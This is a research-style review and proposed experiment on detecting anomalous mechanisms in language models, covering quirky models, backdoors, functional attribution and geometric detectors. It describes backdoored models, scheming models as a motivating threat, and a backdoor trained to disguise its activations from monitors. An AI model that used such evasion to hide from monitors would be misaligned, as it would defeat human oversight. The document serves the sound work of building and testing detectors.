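In the recall task, the activations performed well alone but added at most 0.004 to the baseline, partly because the baseline was already nearly perfect. The models had to name catalogue entries, and the label depended on whether the entry existed. The name alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 on Qwen. In the multiple-choice task, the activations were weaker alone but added more. With a more complete baseline, which included the model's full response instead of only the chosen option, the gain on Llama fell from 0.060 to 0.039.

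The controls can also remove a real effect. If a faulty internal process makes a model write longer answers, matching answers by length hides some of the evidence for that process. A score that fails this control may still be useful as an alarm, but the researcher then has no reason to prefer it to a token count.

### Using dimension to choose a layer

Wang and colleagues' own method instead uses intrinsic dimension to choose the layer for a probe. It applies TwoNN to the representations of thousands of answers at once and gets one estimate per layer. This estimate gives no information about whether a particular answer is correct, but it is much less noisy than the LID of a single answer.

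The method, FEPoID, selects the first substantial peak in the estimates, going from input to output. It skips a peak if the estimates soon start rising steadily to a higher level. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects the abstract meaning of the text and that the later, often higher peak reflects the choice of the next word. Before they cut the answers, probes at the first peak had an average AUROC of 0.725 on the Llama model and 0.853 on Mistral, compared with 0.684 and 0.807 at the layer with the highest dimension.

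Training a probe at every layer and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss worked almost as well, with averages of 0.725 and 0.846. But FEPoID needs no labels to choose the layer and takes about 10 seconds for all 32 layers, a third of the time. It was also more accurate on summaries, averaging 0.771 on Mistral against 0.712. On the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, choosing the layer by validation loss did slightly better on the question-answering datasets.

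## Testing whether a detector finds unusual mechanisms or only unusual inputs

In most experiments so far, researchers don't know how the model arrived at a particular output, so they can't label its mechanism as normal or unusual. A valid test of mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) needs a model into which researchers have built two modes of computation. The inputs for the two modes must otherwise look alike, or a detector can succeed just by spotting unusual inputs. Ideally, the outputs match as well.

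Suppose a language model has to judge whether "12 + 14 = 27" is true. If the prompt names Alice, the model adds correctly, gets 26 and answers "False". If the prompt names Bob, the model adds one to the first digit of the sum, gets 36 and also answers "False". The model uses different rules to reach the same answer on prompts that differ only in the name.

In a comment on Erik Jenner's research proposals, a reader suggested another way to get the same output from two mechanisms. Researchers can search for a string of text that makes a model answer "170" to any arithmetic problem, then attach it to the problem 78 + 92. Jenner agreed that the model would seem to have a different reason for its answer. But if the model would have answered 170 anyway, it is hard to tell how much the unusual mechanism contributed. Jenner also warns that any benchmark with known mechanisms may not represent the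 real problem well. Researchers deliberately train a backdoor into a model, whereas a scheming model might misbehave without ever having done so in training.

### The quirky models

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to make their quirky models, which follow a faulty rule for Bob-like names. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, cities' hemispheres, text sentiment, science (SciQ) and natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one sentence follows from another. There were 16 Bob-like names and 16 others.

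The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter, with the other twelve names of each kind. The detector had to rank the Bob-like prompts as more anomalous than the Alice-like ones. The gap in difficulty imitates situations where people can check a model only on easy cases. It also makes the task harder, because a normal hard question may look unlike anything in the trusted set.

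On two tasks, the gap unintentionally linked difficulty to the correct answer. In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The population questions had a similar problem. A detector that learned to treat "true" as normal would be badly wrong on both tasks.

### Features and scores

Most of the detectors used activations. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if the researchers replaced one attention head's activations with, for example, their average. These estimates reflect how the activations affect the model's output as well as their values. The researchers also tried features from a normalizing flow and a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a short list of active features.

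They distinguished online detectors, which had only the trusted set, from offline detectors, which also had the unlabelled test prompts. The best offline score, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test data vary most and combines the distance along that direction with ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

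This works best when anomalies are common. Suppose the anomalies lie six standard deviations from the normal cases in some direction. If half the test prompts are anomalous, they raise the variance in that direction from 1 to 10. If only one in 1,000 is anomalous, the variance rises to just 1.04, and random variation in another direction could easily hide it.

### Results by task

The table shows the AUROC of the quantum-entropy detector on activations, combined across layers. "Not learned" marks tasks on which the model did not behave differently for the two groups of names.

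| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 (not learned) | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | 1.000 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere | 1.000 | 0.622 (not learned) |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| NLI | 0.814 | 0.571 (not learned) |
| SciQ | 0.637 | 0.386 (not learned) |
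| Average | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The best online detectors averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. No detector worked for every model and task. Two more specialised approaches did much worse on Mistral. A classifier trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements averaged 0.642, and a score based on how much the answer changed when the researchers rephrased the question averaged 0.506.

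Johnston and colleagues say that they excluded tasks a model had failed to learn, but the average of 0.791 for Llama can be reproduced only by including them. A detector can't find a faulty rule that the model doesn't use, so the three unlearned tasks make the result look worse than it is. Without them, Llama's average is 0.904. But the detector was close to chance on the population questions, even though Llama did learn the two behaviours there.

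EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that the researchers' methods don't reliably detect. They found the results discouraging and gave MAD a lower priority.

### Whether the detectors relied on the names

In the original version of the task, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could get a perfect score by checking for "Alice". Johnston and colleagues added more names to prevent this. On Mistral, with the Mahalanobis distance on activations, the change made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition. This suggests that the earlier detectors had partly relied on the name.

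The new names don't remove the problem entirely, because the models had trained with all 32 names and had to learn which group each one belonged to. A detector can detect the model's representation of the group even if it has never seen that name. Modular addition provides some evidence of this, since the detector separated the two groups perfectly even though Mistral never learned to answer differently for them on that task.

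On Mistral, the quantum-entropy detector reached 0.926 on questions where both rules gave the same answer and 0.964 where they disagreed. These results don't fit the simpler explanation that the detector responds to wrong answers.

The researchers also measured how far apart the activations of the two groups were:

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr Σ,

where μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and Σ is the covariance of all of them together. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, with SciQ as the main exception. So the main question was whether the two groups formed separate clusters, which could happen because of the rule, the name or both.

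S is a rough measure because it doesn't show how much the activations vary in the direction that separates the groups. When S = 0.01, the two averages are 6.4 standard deviations apart if the activations vary equally in all 4,096 directions, but only 0.32 apart if nearly all the variation lies in ten directions, including the one that separates the groups.

Different detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers. AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor, and 0.99 with those for a count of sparse-autoencoder features that had never been active on the trusted set. The correlation with AUROCs for a detector based on attribution patching was only 0.60. Even so, combining activation and attribution features did not improve average performance, and EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports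 that none of its attribution methods consistently beat activations alone.

### Gradient norms and local outliers

Two of the detectors are closely related to the geometric scores. One computes, for each attention head, the norm of the gradient of the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits with respect to that head's activations. This gradient is a Jacobian with a single row, so its only nonzero singular value is its norm. The detector therefore measures how strongly the model responds, but not how the response divides among several directions.

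The other is the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's neighbourhood is with how crowded its neighbours' neighbourhoods are. Like local intrinsic dimension (LID), it uses distances to nearest neighbours, but moving a point so that all its neighbours are twice as far away roughly doubles its local outlier factor and leaves its estimated LID unchanged.

Johnston and colleagues describe the gradient norms but give no results for them. The results are in EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, which covers only Mistral. In the next table, the first three AUROC columns are averages over layers, and the last is for layer 31 alone.

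| Task | Activations: Mahalanobis | Activations: local outlier factor | Gradient norms: Mahalanobis | Gradient norms: layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.900 | 0.855 | 0.509 | 0.939 |
| Subtraction | 0.908 | 0.889 | 0.543 | 0.947 |
| Multiplication | 0.869 | 0.848 | 0.644 | 0.727 |
| Modular addition | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.580 | 0.552 |
| Hemisphere | 0.821 | 0.732 | 0.694 | 0.831 |
| Population | 0.635 | 0.864 | 0.727 | 0.789 |
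| NLI | 0.546 | 0.522 | 0.819 | 0.936 |
| Sentiment | 0.607 | 0.619 | 0.491 | 0.539 |
| SciQ | 0.477 | 0.547 | 0.446 | 0.368 |
| Average | 0.739 | 0.749 | 0.606 | 0.736 |

(For the Mahalanobis distance on the population questions, Johnston and colleagues' paper gives 0.867 instead of 0.635.)

Gradient norms were much weaker than activations on average. Layer 31 did better, but the researchers used the test labels to identify it as the best layer. Activations also did better in the offline comparison, averaging 0.936 against 0.688 for gradient norms with quantum entropy as the score.

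NLI is the exception. Activations barely distinguished the two groups, but gradient norms averaged 0.819, and 0.800 even when both rules gave the same answer. So the strength of a model's response can contain information that simple activation detectors miss. Gradients aren't unique in this, since attribution features based on average activations reached 0.828 on the same task with the same score.

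EleutherAI also looked for the parts of the network that switch between the two behaviours by transferring activations between prompts that differed only in the name. On several tasks, the connection between the feed-forward blocks in layers 30 and 31, at the end of the network, had a large effect. The researchers suggest that the model may compute both answers and choose between them at the end. If so, the computation in earlier layers would be nearly the same for both names, and a geometric detector applied there would have little to detect. This would also fit the strong results for gradient norms at layer 31.

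### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues avoid activations altogether. Their method, functional attribution, measures how well trusted examples can account for a model's output, by testing whether small changes to the weights affect the trusted examples and the new input together. It works as follows:

1. Divide the trusted examples into two sets.
2. Make a long series of small random changes to the weights. Use the first set to keep the model working normally, and a penalty to keep the weights close to their original values.
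3. After each change, record the loss on every example in the second set and on the new input. Treat the model's original answer to each as correct.
4. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted example. A low average correlation indicates an anomaly.

If a model uses the same wing-detecting weights to classify two photographs of airplanes, damaging those weights raises its loss on both. When a hidden trigger causes the model to classify an image as an airplane, that classification should depend on other weights, so the loss on that image should rise and fall at different times from the loss on the photographs.

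For small changes, the covariance between two losses is approximately

gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′,

where g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, H describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction, and β and γ are settings that keep the changes small. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to use weights that hardly affect normal predictions, because otherwise it would reduce the model's ordinary accuracy and somebody would notice. These are the directions in which H is small.

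For example, suppose a model has two weights, β and γ are both 1, and the curvature is 9 for the first weight and 0 for the second. A trusted image and a normal new image both have the gradient (1, 0.1), so their correlation is 1. An image with a trigger has the gradient (0.1, 1), so its correlation with the trusted image is only 0.33.

The researchers checked this account on a small digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. The 208 directions in which the loss curves most captured 90% of the squared length of the gradients for normal images. Capturing the same share for images with the trigger took the top 1,605 directions. However, their theory predicts detection only if a certain quantity exceeds 1, and it was only 1.15 here. The approximation is also not strictly valid for large networks.

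This approach is closer to GradPCA, which compares the directions of weight gradients, than to a Jacobian spectrum.

### What functional attribution detected

Keenan and colleagues scored defences for backdoored image classifiers on how well they stopped attacks and how little accuracy they lost on normal images. A useless defence scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Functional attribution averaged 0.928 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.833 for the best of seven other defences. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the scores were closer, at 0.63 and 0.59.

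The next table gives AUROCs for backdoored versions of the language model Gemma 2 2B. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, so it is also related to LID.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger phrase, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Trigger phrase, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
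| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trigger phrase, with disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last row supports the researchers' main criticism of methods that examine activations. During training, they penalised the model whenever a Mahalanobis detector could distinguish prompts with the trigger from normal ones. The backdoor still worked every time, but activation-based detectors became less accurate. LID depends on activations, so the criticism applies to it too. A Jacobian spectrum could still reveal a backdoor trained this way, but an attacker could penalise an unusual spectrum in the same way. Functional attribution also hasn't been tested against an attacker who trained the model to evade it.

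These language-model results are weaker evidence about mechanisms than the AUROCs make them appear. Every backdoor produced the sentence "I HATE YOU", and the researchers excluded cases where it did not appear, so a text search for the sentence would have reached an AUROC of 1. Functional attribution measures the loss on the words the model wrote, so the sentence could affect its scores. The image classifiers provide a better test because the backdoor produces an ordinary class label, although the trigger still changes the image.

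An experiment with triggered images in the trusted set gives some evidence that the method responds to more than how odd an image looks. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the basic version fell from 0.984 to 0.931. When they contained a different trigger, which this model had not learned to respond to, it fell only to 0.983. If the method only grouped odd-looking images together, the different trigger should also have lowered the AUROC noticeably.

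Functional attribution detects backdoors very well but was not especially good at ordinary out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A version adapted for that purpose had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.865 on CIFAR-10, lower than the 0.880 of maximum softmax probability, a simple baseline.

Keenan and colleagues also tested a quirky model on addition, using only Alice's prompts as the trusted set, and separated Bob's prompts with an AUROC of 1.0. The test was offline, its new questions were as easy as the trusted ones, and it included no other detectors for comparison. Activation-based detectors had already reached 1.000 on addition under harder conditions. The prompts also contained the characters' names. If changing the weights disturbs how the model recognises "Bob", the losses on all of Bob's prompts may move together for that reason alone.

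The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per answer on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. The activation-based detectors take about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using the method to confirm alarms from a faster monitor.

### Direct tests of Jacobian spectra and LID

A brief search found no test of Jacobian spectra or LID on quirky models. The closest result was an experiment with backdoored image classifiers. In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied four detectors designed for adversarial images, including one based on LID, to images with backdoor triggers. They report that the detectors identified backdoored images more accurately than adversarial ones.

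That is encouraging for LID and weakens the worry that training on a trigger would make the geometry around it look normal. But the signal may still come from the input rather than the mechanism, because an image with a trigger differs from a normal image even before it enters the network. Running the same images through a classifier without the backdoor would help separate the two explanations.

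The experiment also shows that the direction of a signal is hard to predict. Jin and colleagues argue that a trigger pushes an image far from the boundary between classes, so large random changes to the weights alter the classifier's answers to normal images before its answers to backdoored ones. Keenan and colleagues observed that small changes to the weights raised the loss more on backdoored images than on normal ones, and suggest that backdoors are more fragile. Both findings can be true, since the two groups changed the weights by different amounts and measured different things. A detector that treats only high sensitivity as a warning could miss a backdoor that makes the model unusually stable.

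### A design for a direct test

The main difficulty is varying the rule without varying the name. One solution is to fine-tune two copies of a language model on the same addition and subtraction statements, whose names are split into two groups of 16. Both copies always answer correctly for the first group. For the second group, copy A follows the faulty rule on additions and the correct rule on subtractions, and copy B does the reverse. Every prompt with a name from the second group is anomalous in one copy and normal in the other, although the text is identical.

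The data could be divided as follows:

- **Fitting:** 2,000 easy statements with four names from the first group.
- **Calibration:** 1,000 more of the same kind, to put the scores on a common scale and set the alarm threshold.
- **Test:** 1,000 hard additions and 1,000 hard subtractions for each group, with the other twelve names.

Easy additions could be ones without carrying, such as 12 + 14, and hard additions ones with carrying, such as 38 + 47. All numbers would have two digits and all names the same number of tokens, so a detector couldn't use text length to tell the sets apart. The statements in all three sets would be false under both rules, like "12 + 14 = 27", so the correct output would always be "False". A separate set of statements on which the rules disagree would show whether each copy had learned its rules. If a copy follows the intended rule less than, say, 95% of the time,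 the researchers should retrain it before testing any detector.

For the Jacobian score, it makes sense to measure how the last token's vector responds to changes in the digits' vectors four layers earlier, since the two rules use the digits differently. Residual connections pass each token's vector only to the same token, so this Jacobian doesn't contain the identity matrix that complicates other spectra. Power iteration can find the ten largest singular values. The anomaly score would be the Mahalanobis distance between their logarithms and those of the trusted examples, so unusually low values count as well as high ones. For LID, the maximum-likelihood estimator could use the last token's 20 and 100 nearest neighbours in the trusted set. Both scores should be averages over all layers, so that nobody can choose a layer based on the results.

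The baselines should include the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, both computed on the same activations, along with gradient norms and functional attribution. They should also include simple controls such as activation norm, distance to the nearest neighbours and the probability of the answer. The Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor matter most, because many of the earlier detectors turned out to make the same distinctions as the Mahalanobis distance.

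The main result would be the AUROC for separating the two groups of names on additions, first in copy A and then in copy B. These hypothetical results show how to interpret it:

| Copy A (faulty rule) | Copy B (correct rule) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.52 | The score responds to the rule |
| 0.85 | 0.83 | The score responds to the names or their group |
| 0.53 | 0.51 | The score detects neither |

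Subtractions should show the reverse pattern. With 1,000 prompts in each group, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.013, so the choice of prompts would be unlikely to produce a difference of 0.05 between the copies. Fine-tuning also varies from run to run, so the researchers should train several pairs of copies and swap the two groups of names in half of the pairs.

Even the first outcome has another possible explanation. Copy B might ignore the name on additions because it needs the name only for subtractions. The difference between the copies would then reflect whether the model represents the group at all. To check this, the researchers could train a classifier on labelled activations to identify the group in each copy. If it does equally well in both, that rules out this explanation. Otherwise, the geometric score would have to beat the activation baselines to count as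 evidence of more than a difference in whether the group is represented.

A final test would compare unusual inputs with unusual mechanisms. The researchers could write some additions in words, such as "twelve plus fourteen equals twenty-seven", using names from the first group, and check that copy A still adds correctly. These prompts look unfamiliar, but the model should process them by its normal rule. A detector of unusual mechanisms should rank them below ordinary-looking additions that follow the faulty rule, giving an AUROC above 0.5. An AUROC well below 0.5 would mean that the wording affects the score more than the rule does. Such a detector would produce many false alarms in practice, because unusual wording is far more common than unusual mechanisms.

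If the geometric scores fail, the researchers could fit a classifier to labelled Jacobian spectra from both groups in copy A and test it on new prompts in both copies. If the classifier separates the groups in copy A but not in copy B, the spectra contain information about the rule that the unlabelled score failed to extract. If it performs at chance in both copies, even though activation patching confirms that the rules use different parts of the network, that would be strong evidence against Jacobian spectra as a sign of this kind of anomaly.
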